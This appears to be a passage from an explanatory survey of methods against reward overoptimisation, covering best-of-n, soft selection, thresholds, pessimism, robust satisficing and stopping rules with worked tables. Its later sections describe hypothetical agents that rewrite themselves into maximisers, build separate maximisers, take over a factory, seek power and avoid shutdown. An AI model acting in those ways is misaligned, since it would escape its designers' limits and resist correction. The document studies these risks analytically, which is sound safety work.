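2. Replace each score with its rank u, the fraction of answers that score lower.
3. Find the n at which a small increase no longer changes average true value.

A small increase in n makes answers with u above exp(−1/n) more likely and all others less likely. When n is 10, the dividing line is 0.905. At the peak, the effects on the two groups cancel out. If v(u) is the average true value of answers at rank u, this means

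∫ v(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The method uses true values only once, and the developer can then use the same n for new answers of the same kind.

In an invented example from the paper, true value is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled so that the best answer is worth 1. It rises until u is about 0.92, then falls to zero at the very top. Khalaf and colleagues apply best-of-n to this example but not thresholds, which the last two rows add:

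| Rule | Average looks | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 1 | 0.19 |
| Best of 12 | 12 | 0.68 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 0.27 |
| Best of 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| First with u above 0.865 | 7.4 | 0.80 |
| First with u above 0.99 | 100 | 0.16 |

Best-of-n does best with 12 or 13 draws. As in Gans's example, accepting the first answer whose score meets a moderate threshold does better with fewer draws, but setting the threshold too high does worse than taking the first answer drawn. Choosing a good threshold requires the same knowledge of the answers' true values as choosing a good n.

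### Softer selection

Soft best-of-n also doesn't always pick the top-scoring answer. It draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is zero, every answer drawn is equally likely to be picked, and as λ grows, the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. With scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a λ of 10, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose taking the best of a random number of draws. If that number is one plus a Poisson random variable, the rule's divergence is nearly the lowest possible for the average score it achieves. When scores are spread evenly, the divergence exceeds that minimum by at most about 0.007 nats.

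Their first experiment with a language model used 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post. They treated one reward model's scores as the true values and made a flawed score by reversing the order near the top. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% from around 50 draws onward. The demonstration is useful, but the researchers built in the kind of error that soft selection helps with.

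A second experiment used reward models trained on comparisons. It covered 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each, and true value was again the score of a larger reward model, this time trained on human preferences. In some runs, true value rose and then fell as n increased, particularly when the reward model had learned from fewer comparisons or from comparisons with mistakes. In others, it fell from the start, so the best policy was not to select. In a few, it fell or stayed level at first and rose only when n was large.

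Where true value peaked as n grew, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached about the same peak as best-of-n with the best n. Its true value stayed close to that peak as n grew further, so drawing too many answers did less harm. Choosing λ still required true values, which can be hard to get where they matter most. If a developer gets true values for 1,000 answers, only about ten will be in the top 1% by score, and answers in that range largely determine how best-of-100 performs.

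### Choosing a robot's next movement

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied best-of-n in robot control, entirely in simulation. A vision-language-action model, which uses camera images and a written instruction to propose robot movements, generated up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. A separate simulator predicted what each sequence would do over the next five steps, and the score weighted safety and task progress equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeated.

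Khattar and colleagues scored outputs with a simulator rather than a learned reward model, and deliberately gave the simulator one of three errors: random noise of about 10 centimetres in the predicted positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly, or an arm that responded too strongly. This let them compare each score with the score from an accurate simulator. They used 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty and repeated each of the 60 cases ten times in every condition.

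Over all the cases, more candidates helped even with a flawed simulator:

| Candidates and simulator | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| 75 candidates, flawed simulator | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| 75 candidates, accurate simulator | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Safe completion means finishing the task without breaking any safety rule. Because of errors in the simulator, the robot missed nearly half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible reduction in violations, but choosing from 75 candidates was still no worse than having only one.

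In some groups of tasks, performance got worse as candidates were added. When the arm responded too strongly in the simulator, safe completion in the hardest tasks near a person fell from 82% (41 of 50 episodes) with 30 candidates to 70% (35 of 50) with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a task of handing over a can of soda with position noise, completion fell from 50% (five of ten episodes) with five candidates to 10% (one of ten) with 75. These samples are small, and Khattar and colleagues picked these cases because they showed the effect strongly.

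They then tried soft best-of-n with 75 candidates and four values of λ. The table compares ordinary best-of-n with the λ they highlight for each error:

| Simulator error | λ | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% → 53.0% | 7.8% → 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% → 52.2% | 9.5% → 7.2% |
| Position noise | 2 | 44.5% → 45.8% | 9.8% → 8.2% |

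Safe completion improved by about one to four percentage points. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because picking the best of four settings on the same 600 episodes is itself a case of the optimizer's curse. No single λ was best for every error, and a λ of 0.5 lost most of the benefit of selection in the two cases where the arm's response was wrong.

Changing the weights on safety and task progress slightly improved both measures when the arm responded too strongly, but made both worse when it responded too weakly. Another remedy is to lower a candidate's score when there is reason to doubt that score, instead of softening the choice among all candidates.

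### Thresholds for some objectives but not others

When an answer has several scores, an agent can satisfice on some and maximise another. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies this idea to language models and credits it to Simon. The method, SITAlign, maximises one main objective and asks only that the others reach a threshold. The researchers tested it on three pairs of objectives:

| Maximised | Given a threshold |
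|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summary quality | Faithfulness to the source |

To motivate the thresholds, the researchers grouped answers by their score from a harmlessness reward model, on a scale from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless. If almost all answers above −12 are acceptable, a system that keeps raising the score may become less helpful with little gain in harmlessness.

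SITAlign works while the language model is writing, without retraining it. At each step, it considers ten possible next tokens and estimates how an answer continuing from each would score on every objective. It then favours tokens that lead to a high score on the main objective, with a penalty for departing from the base distribution. It gives a secondary objective weight only if that objective is on course to miss its threshold. A method with fixed weights would keep trading helpfulness for harmlessness even when the answer was already harmless enough.

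SITAlign's threshold applies to the average over possible continuations, so an individual answer can still fall below it. SITAlign also uses a quick approximation to set the weights. It therefore satisfices less strictly than Simon's house seller, who never accepts an offer below the minimum.

GPT-4 compared each method's answers with a baseline model's, and the researchers counted how often each method won or tied. They set the threshold for the secondary objective to give a 50% rate of wins and ties on that objective. When harmlessness was the secondary objective, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of a leading method that combines objectives with fixed weights. The other method did better on the secondary objectives, as expected, because it kept optimizing them. Raising SITAlign's threshold improved the secondary objective only up to a point and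 reduced helpfulness.

These results show that thresholds can change the balance between objectives, at least as judged by GPT-4. They don't show whether thresholds prevent overoptimisation, which the paper leaves for future research. SITAlign still maximises the helpfulness score, and a threshold on harmlessness doesn't correct errors in that score.

The threshold may also become less reliable when answers are selected for helpfulness. The 90% figure came from answers that nobody had selected this way. Among answers chosen for a very high helpfulness score, a larger share of those above −12 might be harmful, particularly if the details that make an answer helpful also make it dangerous.

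Khattar and colleagues found a similar problem with their robots. They tested a rule that discards every candidate movement with a predicted safety violation, then picks the one with the most predicted progress. On saved decisions from the runs with position noise, the rule chose an unsafe movement 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. With more candidates, the rule had more chances to find an unsafe movement that was wrongly predicted to be safe and had high predicted progress.

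## Discounting doubtful scores and paying for better ones

An agent that knows something about the errors in its scores has other choices besides stopping early. If it can run only a fixed number of evaluations, it can use some of them to make its scores more accurate instead of looking at more options.

### More options or better evaluation

Suppose an agent can afford 100 evaluations. True values are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and each evaluation adds a normal error with a variance of 4. The agent can evaluate 100 options once each, or evaluate fewer options several times and average the results. If the errors are independent, averaging k evaluations reduces the error variance to 4/k. An agent that evaluates m options k times each and takes the one with the highest average gets, on average, a true value of

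(average highest of m standard normal draws) / √(1 + 4/k)

The third column of the table gives the results. The last two columns show what happens if half or all of the error variance is systematic, so that repetition doesn't reduce it.

| Options | Evaluations of each | True value, all error random | True value, half systematic | True value, all systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
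| 50 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 20 | 5 | 1.39 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.30 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

With random errors, the agent does best in this table by checking 20 options five times each. Checking 100 options once each gives it more good options to choose from, but it can hardly tell which they are. It can rank ten options well by checking each one ten times, but there may be no excellent option among them. Repeated checks also bring the winning option's score closer to its true value. The winner of 100 single checks scores 5.61 on average, about 4.5 above its true value. With 20 options checked five times each, the gap is 1.1.

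Repeating evaluations helps less when they are less noisy. If each evaluation had an error variance of 1, evaluating each of 50 options twice would yield 1.84, compared with 1.77 for 100 options once each and 1.70 for 20 options five times each.

An agent does better still if it uses earlier results to decide what to check next. It could check 50 options once, drop all but the top ten, and check each of the remaining ten another five times. This also takes 100 evaluations, but it yields a true value of about 1.6 because the agent uses half of its evaluations on options that look promising.

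If all the error is systematic, repeating a check wastes a chance to look at another option. Even if only half the error is systematic, checking 50 options twice is no better than checking 100 once.

A second evaluation method may help when repeating the first doesn't. Suppose half the error variance is systematic, and the second method's errors are as large as the first's but independent of them. Checking 50 options once with each method brings the chosen option's true value back up to 1.30. A delivery planner could therefore gain more by asking a driver about each route than by timing it again.

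### Judging options by a cautious estimate

When better scores would take too much computation, an agent can lower the scores it doubts. In decision theory and machine learning, *pessimism* means judging an option by a deliberately low estimate, such as its score minus one standard deviation of its error. Option A from the earlier example scores 3 with an error variance of 4, so its low estimate is 1. Option B scores 2 with an error variance of 0.5, so its low estimate is about 1.29, and the agent chooses B.

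Bayesian shrinkage favours A instead if options of this kind are good enough on average. The pessimist chooses B whatever that average is, so it requires no estimate of it, but it sometimes rejects an option with a higher expected value because that option's score is less certain.

Often the agent doesn't know the likely error of each individual score, only how large errors tend to be under the base distribution. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study what a selection rule can achieve with a score of known average accuracy. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the scores under the base distribution. For a rule that chooses option x with probability P(x), let C be the average of P(x)/B(x) over the options it chooses. If the rule picks at random from the top tenth, every option it can choose is ten times as likely as before, so C is 10. In general,

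average size of the error in the chosen option ≤ √C × ε

So picking from the top tenth can expose the agent to an average error of at most 3.2ε.

Best-of-n makes no option more than n times as likely, so its average error is at most √n × ε. This limit grows with n, but a small n may not turn up any good options. n controls both how widely the agent searches and how strongly it trusts the score, and no value is always right for both. Huang and colleagues prove that, for every n, there are cases in which the true value of best-of-n falls short of what a good rule achieves by roughly ε^(2/3), while the best possible rule has a shortfall proportional to ε. If ε is 0.001, these shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

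Their alternative uses a separate number, β, for caution:

P(x) = B(x) × max(0, (score of x − λ)/β)

The requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 determines λ. The rule never chooses an option that scores below λ. Above λ, the factor that multiplies an option's base probability rises linearly with the score, whereas the best rule under a KL divergence penalty makes it rise exponentially. The linear rise comes from a different penalty, the chi-squared divergence, which equals (C − 1)/2 and therefore limits the error directly.

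In practice, the agent first draws a sample of options to estimate λ. It then draws options one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. This is equivalent to satisficing with a random threshold, which the agent redraws uniformly between λ and the highest possible score before considering each option.

In Gans's example with three outputs, the highest-scoring output is a rare poor one. The pessimistic rule does best with a β of about 0.072. It then chooses the good output about 96% of the time and the poor one otherwise, for an average true value of 0.878. The best rule under a KL divergence penalty gets 0.862, and a threshold of 0.60 gets 0.880. But if β is below 0.0004, the pessimistic rule always chooses the poor output.

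Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β, the shortfall is as small as any rule can guarantee, up to a constant factor. Once the agent has drawn enough options, the guarantee for its β holds however many more it draws. But setting β correctly requires knowing both ε and how far good options are from the base distribution, and the rule needs somewhat more draws than best-of-n.

In their experiments, the pessimistic rule had a smaller advantage over best-of-n than the theory might suggest. They used four reward models to choose among up to 8,192 answers from a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, to each question in three test sets. On school mathematics with the weakest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% compared with taking a single answer, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. The pessimistic rule did better in eight of the 12 combinations of reward model and test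 set, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic rule, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β for it but kept n fixed at 8,192.

They suspect that the gap was small because every answer was either right or wrong. Their theory predicts that in such cases, best-of-n with a well-chosen n does nearly as well as possible.

### When success means winning comparisons

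Block, a co-author of that study, later defended best-of-n with Sriraman in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026). They measure success by win rate, the probability that the chosen option is truly better than a random draw from the base distribution, with ties counting as half. They argue that win rate suits language models better than average true value, because reward models usually learn from comparisons and nobody observes a true value as a number.

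Measured by win rate, best-of-n with the right n is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rule, while the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues can be worse by an arbitrarily large factor. This is consistent with the earlier proof, which concerned a different goal. Best-of-n did badly there because of rare options whose scores were wrong by a large amount, but a win rate counts losing by a large amount the same as losing by a little.

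Win rate is a poor goal when some mistakes are much worse than others. A planner whose routes save a minute on 99 days and cause a crash on the hundredth has a win rate of about 99%. Win rate seems reasonable for judging which of two summaries reads better.

Even by win rate, best-of-n eventually gets worse as n grows. Sriraman and Block propose drawing many options and picking at random from the top-scoring fraction. This is a quantilizer, and the argument in their proof shows how selective it should be. Let p be the fraction of random pairs that the score puts in the wrong order. If we judge by score, a random choice from the top fraction q beats a random draw with probability 1 − q/2. But the quantilizer can make each option up to 1/q times as likely, so the score may be wrong about as many as p/q of these comparisons. That gives

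true win rate ≥ 1 − q/2 − p/q

If the score gets a fraction p of pairs wrong and the agent chooses from the top fraction q, the guarantee is highest when q = √(2p). For example, if the score gets 1% of pairs wrong, the agent should choose from the top 14%, which guarantees a win rate of 86%. Choosing from the top 2% guarantees only 49%, which is worse than the 50% from not selecting at all.

If the score gets more than one pair in eight wrong, no q guarantees a win rate above 50%. The agent may still gain from selecting, because the guarantee assumes the wrong comparisons are concentrated on the options the agent favours. But it can't tell whether it will gain without knowing where the errors are.

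### Marking down unfamiliar answers

The rules so far limit how far the agent departs from the base distribution, without asking which scores are most likely to be wrong. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They borrow from research on exploration, in which a learning agent gets a bonus for situations it can't predict well. Their method, which they call caution, turns that bonus into a penalty:

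1. Take the internal numbers that a reward model produces partway through reading an answer.
2. Train a second, smaller network to predict those numbers on ordinary answers from the language model.
3. For each new answer, measure how wrong the prediction is, and subtract a multiple of that from the score.
4. Choose the answer with the highest reduced score.

The second network's predictions are less accurate for answers unlike those it was trained on, so its error roughly measures how unfamiliar an answer is. Training it requires questions and the language model's answers, but no human judgements.

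Yu and colleagues trained the second network on school mathematics problems. They tested the method on new problems of the same kind, on harder mathematics, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks outside mathematics. The table shows the highest accuracy reached with any number of answers up to 512, followed by the accuracy with 512 answers.

| Test | Score only | Penalty only | Score minus penalty |
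|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Subtracting the penalty helped on every test, and helped a lot with 512 answers. But on the two harder tests, the agent did even better by ignoring the score and choosing the answer with the smallest penalty, which is the most familiar one. A score that poor may be of no use to the agent. The paper describes accuracy on school mathematics as rising steadily with more answers, but its figures show that accuracy ended 1.5 points below its peak.

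In one comparison, a larger second network roughly halved the prediction error but reduced final accuracy from 82.2% to 80.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that the more accurate network also predicts unusual answers well, so it no longer distinguishes them from ordinary ones.

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also ignored the requested format, and Yu and colleagues think this probably contributed to the penalty. Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from favouring correctly formatted answers, and that part of the gain might not carry over to tasks where format matters less.

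The penalty measures unfamiliarity, not error, so it can't help when a common answer's score is too high. In Wahi's example with score B, the model produces the overrated output half the time, so the penalty would probably be smallest for that output. But an original and excellent answer could receive a large penalty.

Pessimism can also leave an agent with no basis for choosing. Suppose two scoring rules both fit everything the agent has seen. One rates the first answer good and the second bad, and the other does the reverse. An agent that judges each answer by its lowest rating considers both bad, although one of them must be good. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) gives an example like this, where pessimism fails to return a good answer.

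*Best-of-Tails* sets the degree of pessimism separately for each question. It moves towards best-of-n or stronger penalties depending on how heavy the upper tail of the scores is. It did better than fixed rules in tests of mathematics, multiple-choice reasoning and human preferences.

### Meeting a requirement despite the largest error

A pessimistic method still picks the option with the highest value, but uses more cautious estimates. Ben-Haim's *robust satisficing* starts from a requirement and picks the option with the highest robustness, which is the ratio of an option's safety margin to its typical error, as described earlier. It belongs to info-gap decision theory, which is meant for situations where nobody knows the probabilities of different errors.

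Suppose a driver has to be back within 240 minutes. Route C should take 200 minutes and route D 210, but C crosses an area with unpredictable traffic. Its estimate is typically wrong by 20 minutes, and D's by 10. A planner who minimises estimated time takes C. But C has a robustness of only (240 − 200)/20 = 2, which means that an error of more than twice the typical size could make the driver late. D has a robustness of (240 − 210)/10 = 3, so the robust satisficer takes D, although it expects D to be slower.

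The choice depends on the deadline:

| Deadline | Robustness of C | Robustness of D |
|---|---|---|
| 210 minutes | 0.5 | 0 |
| 220 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| 240 minutes | 2 | 3 |

A planner with a tight deadline needs the faster estimate despite its risk, but reliability matters more when the deadline is loose. Ben-Haim calls this change a preference reversal, and it means that someone has to decide what result is good enough before comparing the options. An agent that tries to minimize average time has no such threshold.

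The main criticism is that this kind of robustness depends on a best estimate that may be badly wrong. Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, concludes that the theory can't deal with the severe uncertainty it assumes. The calculation starts at the best estimate and moves outwards until it reaches the first failure, so what happens further away doesn't affect the result. *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012) makes the same objection to other methods that measure robustness as a distance from an estimate.

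*Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2009) gives an example in which an option that fails over most of the possible range ranks as more robust than one that succeeds over most of it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100, and the best estimate is 50. Plan E works only if the quantity is between 40 and 60. Plan F works everywhere except between 55 and 57. The robustness calculation measures how far the quantity can move from 50 before a plan fails. That distance is 10 for E and 5 for F, so E ranks higher, even though F works over 98% of the range and E over only 20%.

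In a partial reply, Ben-Haim proves that under certain conditions, the more robust option is also more likely to meet the requirement. One sufficient condition is that each option's true value is distributed around its estimate, with a spread proportional to its typical error and the same shape for all options. The agent doesn't need to know the shape or the actual spread. For example, if the errors are normal and their standard deviations equal the typical errors, C meets the 240-minute deadline 97.7% of the time and D 99.9%. If the standard deviations are twice as large, D is still the better choice, meeting the deadline 93% of the time compared with 84% for C.

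This reply answers the objection for the van. Each route succeeds at every journey time below 240 minutes and fails at every time above, so the ranking can't change at times far from the estimate. The reply doesn't work for plans E and F, because F fails in a narrow band and works again beyond it. It also doesn't help an agent whose best estimate is far off, which is the case Sniedovich has in mind. If the formula's estimate for route D leaves out 45 minutes of parking trouble, the trip will take about 255 minutes, and D will probably miss the deadline despite its robustness of 3.

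### Stopping under a known limit on the error

Robust satisficing compares finished options, but many AI systems improve one way of behaving step by step, and need a rule for stopping before a step that might do harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact stopping rule for cases where there is a known limit on how far the agent's score can depart from true value.

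They describe each policy, or way of behaving, by how often it takes each action in each situation. Early actions can count for more than later ones. A policy's score and its true value are both weighted sums of these frequencies, but with different weights. Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of possible policies, and the angle between the two directions measures the error in the score. At 0° the score ranks every policy correctly, while at 90° moving straight in the direction of the score doesn't change true value.

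Suppose the agent knows that the angle is at most θ. The rule is to stop before a step if

gain in score per unit of distance < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance

where distance measures how much the policy's frequencies change. With a θ of 30°, the agent stops when its next step would raise the score less than half as fast as a step straight in the direction of the score.

To see why, suppose the next step points at an angle φ from the direction of the score. The direction of true value could be up to θ away on the other side of the score's direction, so the step could point as much as φ + θ away from it. The step can therefore lower true value if φ + θ is more than 90°, or equivalently if cos φ is less than sin θ. Here cos φ is the step's gain in score as a share of the largest possible gain.

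The first step can usually go straight in the direction of the score. Later, the agent runs into limits on what it can do, such as the fact that taking one action more often means taking another less often. It then has to move along those limits, at a growing angle to the direction it wants. This invented example has three steps of equal length and a θ of 30°:

| Step | Angle from the score | Gain in score | Gain in true value, worst case | Gain in true value, error on the other side |
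|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 45° | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 75° | 0.26 | −0.26 | 0.71 |

The rule stops the agent after the second step because the third could lower true value by 0.26. But if the error is in the opposite direction, the third step would have raised true value by 0.71. The agent can't tell which case it is in, so avoiding the possible loss means giving up the possible gain.

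Karwowski and colleagues measured this loss in small simulated tasks, such as finding a path through a grid. When they optimised a flawed score without stopping early, true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With the stopping rule and the correct angle, it never fell. But the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task, and tended to lose less when the angle was small. About four in five experiments had no fall to prevent, so the rule often gave up reward unnecessarily. The rule makes most sense where such a fall would be unacceptable.

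The same paper also shows how to find the policy with the best guaranteed true value among all possible policies, instead of stopping somewhere along one path. The agent splits the policy's list of frequencies into a part in the direction of the score and a part at right angles to it, then maximises the first part minus tan θ times the second. This is again a form of pessimism, because it penalises everything in the policy that the score doesn't account for.

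HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' method for choosing a number of draws, needs true values for a sample of answers. This stopping rule instead needs the angle θ, though estimating θ may itself require an expert to judge some behaviour. The rule also requires the agent to work out how often a policy takes each action in each situation, which takes a lot of computation in large tasks. If the agent overestimates θ, it stops sooner than necessary but stays safe. Underestimating θ can remove the protection, and in the worst case true value falls as far as it would have without a stopping rule.

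## Whether a satisficing agent remains one

All the rules so far assume that the agent keeps following them. But an agent that can rewrite its own program or build other agents can treat changing its rule as another option. If it accepts any option that is good enough, it may choose to become a maximiser.

A satisficing agent can still choose the highest-scoring option, because that option passes the "good enough" test whenever any option does. Dumas (2023), in *Satisficing Reinforcement learning*, notes that a maximiser counts as a satisficer by Simon's definition. Simon's house seller avoids the problem because offers arrive in an order the seller doesn't control, and the seller takes the first acceptable one. A machine that plans its own actions has no such order built in. If its only instruction is to find a plan that scores at least 9, its choice depends on how it searches.

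### Three designs that people call satisficing

Suppose that a factory robot should make about ten parts. Its designer might give it one of these rules:

- *Maximise a capped score.* Each part counts up to the tenth, further parts count for nothing, and the robot picks the plan with the highest average.
- *Maximise the chance of reaching a target.* The robot picks the plan most likely to produce at least ten parts.
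- *Accept any plan that is good enough.* The robot may pick any plan that produces at least nine parts on average.

Here are five plans it might consider:

| Plan | Average parts | Average, counting at most ten | Chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make nine | 9 | 9 | 0% |
| Make ten | 9.95 | 9.95 | 95% |
| Make ten and check them | 9.99 | 9.99 | 99% |
| Take over the factory and make a million | 999,990 | 9.9999 | 99.999% |
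| Gamble on a 1% chance of a million | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1% |

An agent following either maximising rule takes over the factory. This gains less than a hundredth of a part, or about one percentage point of certainty, over checking the parts, but neither rule counts anything against it. A cap removes the incentive to make more parts but not the incentive to be more certain of having ten. The designer could subtract a penalty for the extra effort, but this only covers drawbacks that someone remembered to include.

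The two maximising rules can still lead to different choices. Given a choice between nine parts for certain and a coin toss for ten or none, the robot with the capped score takes the nine, while the one that maximises its chance of reaching ten takes the coin toss.

The third rule accepts all five plans, including the gamble, which will almost certainly produce nothing. A robot that follows this rule has no drive to take over the factory, but the rule also gives it no reason to avoid doing so.

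*AISC project SatisfIA*, a research proposal, gives a more careful example of a goal. A robot butler should prepare 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C, in at most ten minutes and for at most $1, with at least a 95% probability of success. The proposal contrasts this with maximizing the probability of success. The 95% threshold gives the butler no reason to pursue certainty, but a butler that takes extreme measures to reach 99.999% also meets the requirement.

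### Armstrong's argument

*Aspiration-based Q-learning* quotes AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a satisficer able to improve itself can easily reach its goal by becoming a maximiser.

Armstrong argues that a maximiser gets at least as high an average score as a satisficer would in the same position, unless other agents punish it for being a maximiser. It can carry out the satisficer's plan or a better one, so if the satisficer has any plan that reaches its threshold, becoming a maximiser reaches it too. Changing its own program may also be much simpler than working out a detailed plan, so a satisficer that tries simple options first might come to this one early. If it can't change its own program, it might build a separate maximiser, which could keep maximising long after the satisficer had reached its threshold.

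The argument shows only that the agent would permit the change. If the agent can reach its threshold without changing, then changing and staying the same are both acceptable, and it has no preference between them.

One of Armstrong's readers found a case where the agent does need to change. A contestant on a game show wants at least nine prizes on average. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, which she can refuse to get ten instead. A contestant who satisfices at every step will accept the nine, so her average before the toss is 8.5. A maximiser will refuse them and average nine, so before the toss the contestant can meet her target by becoming a maximiser but not by remaining a satisficer.

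But the contestant doesn't have to become a maximiser in everything she does. She could commit to refusing the first offer, or choose a complete plan before the toss and stick to it. The example shows that accepting the first good option at each step can defeat a goal for the whole sequence. This gives her a reason to change one later decision. If she needed only 8.5 prizes on average, she would have no reason to change anything.

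Armstrong later wrote that the real problem with satisficers is that their behaviour is undefined, not what they want. He imagined an agent that needs an average score of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The agent could just press the button, or it could first send out another machine to turn the universe into cream cheese and then press the button. Both plans reach the required score. A designer who wants the agent to do only what is necessary has to define "necessary" and build that definition in. One way to rule out most of the strange plans is to draw options from a safe base distribution, as a quantilizer does.

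### A satisficer with an upper limit

Armstrong also described a *doubly bounded satisficer*, which must keep its average score between a lower and an upper bound. It can't accept becoming a maximiser of that score if this would raise the average above the upper bound.

A satisficing agent could, however, become a maximiser of something else. For example, it could maximise a function that equals 1 when its score is within the bounds and 0 otherwise, which would bring back the drive to make certain that the score is within them. It could also build a machine that maximises some unrelated quantity, as long as its own average score stayed within the bounds.

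An average within the bounds can also come from extreme choices. Suppose an agent will choose between two options whose values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average value of its choices must be between 0.49 and 0.51. Always taking the better option gives an average of 2/3, and always taking the worse one gives 1/3. Choosing at random gives 1/2, which is within the bounds, but so does tossing a coin to decide whether to maximise or minimise. Researchers who study such agents with the mathematician Jobst Heitzig give the example of a machine that should restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level. It might choose at random between an ice age and runaway warming, with odds that give the right average.

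The agent may even do better by not learning what its options are worth. Once it learns that the two options are worth 0.8 and 0.9, no choice can bring its average into range, although choosing blindly would have done so. Depending on what it does in such cases, it may prefer not to find out. Armstrong offered the design as an example of an agent that doesn't immediately want to become a maximiser, not as something to build.

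### Why many rules tend to keep options open

A satisficer that never becomes a maximiser may still behave like one in some ways. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use the video game Pac-Man to explain why. A ghost kills Pac-Man if he goes left, but he can end up with either a cherry or an apple if he goes right.

Suppose that the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six ways to assign these values. The table counts how many of the six make each result more likely under four rules:

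| Rule | Survival more likely | Equally likely | Death more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Take the lowest value | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pick at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over the six assignments, Pac-Man survives two-thirds of the time under every rule. This is because two of the three outcomes require him to survive and each value is assigned to each outcome equally often, not because any rule favours survival as such.

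The general theorem compares a small group of outcomes with a larger group that contains n copies of it. Roughly, this means there are n separate ways to swap the small group's outcomes with outcomes in the larger group while leaving the whole set of options unchanged. If the values in any assignment are rearranged among the outcomes in every possible way, then for every rearrangement that makes the agent more likely to choose from the small group, at least n make it more likely to choose from the larger one. This holds for any rule that depends only on the average values of the available options. Such rules include best-of-n, random choice among acceptable options, and quantilizing when every option has the same base probability.

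In this work, seeking power means moving to a position from which the agent could do well at many different goals. Such a position usually leaves more outcomes open, so the theorem often implies a tendency to choose it.

Lowering the threshold doesn't remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. Suppose an agent can shut down or bring about any of 99 other outcomes, all of which require it to keep running. If 50 of the 100 outcomes are acceptable, including shutting down, an agent that picks an acceptable outcome at random will shut down only 2% of the time.

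The theorem also requires that changing the agent's goal can redirect it. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an early learning method called DQN doesn't learn to leave the first room, so changing the value of the items can't send it elsewhere. A method that explores three more rooms can find a sword there, and will leave the first room if the sword is worth more than the key in that room. Turner and Tadepalli therefore expect the tendency to become stronger as learning methods improve.

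How much this matters for a real agent depends on how someone chose its goal. The theorem counts rearrangements of values, but designers don't assign values at random. If a designer gives only shutting down an acceptable score, a satisficer will shut down, however many other outcomes there are. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use something besides value. For example, a quantilizer with human behaviour as its base distribution also uses how often people choose an option. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

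### Small concessions that grow over time

An agent can also deteriorate gradually, through changes to itself that each look almost harmless. An earlier proof showed that the ability to self-modify does not harm a perfectly rational agent. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that it can harm an agent that may choose any action whose value is within ε of the best, which is in effect a satisficer with a threshold just below the maximum.

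The trouble comes from *discounting*, which means counting future value for less than present value. Suppose that value one step later counts for γ times as much, where γ is less than 1. A change that will cost the agent L from step t onwards then reduces the value it expects today by only γ^(t−1) × L. The agent accepts the change if this is at most ε, so the loss at step t can be as large as

ε / γ^(t−1)

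until it reaches everything the agent could have gained. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, that is 1/(1 − γ). The table takes γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, so the most an agent can gain from any step onwards is 10:

| Step | Largest loss from that step onwards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

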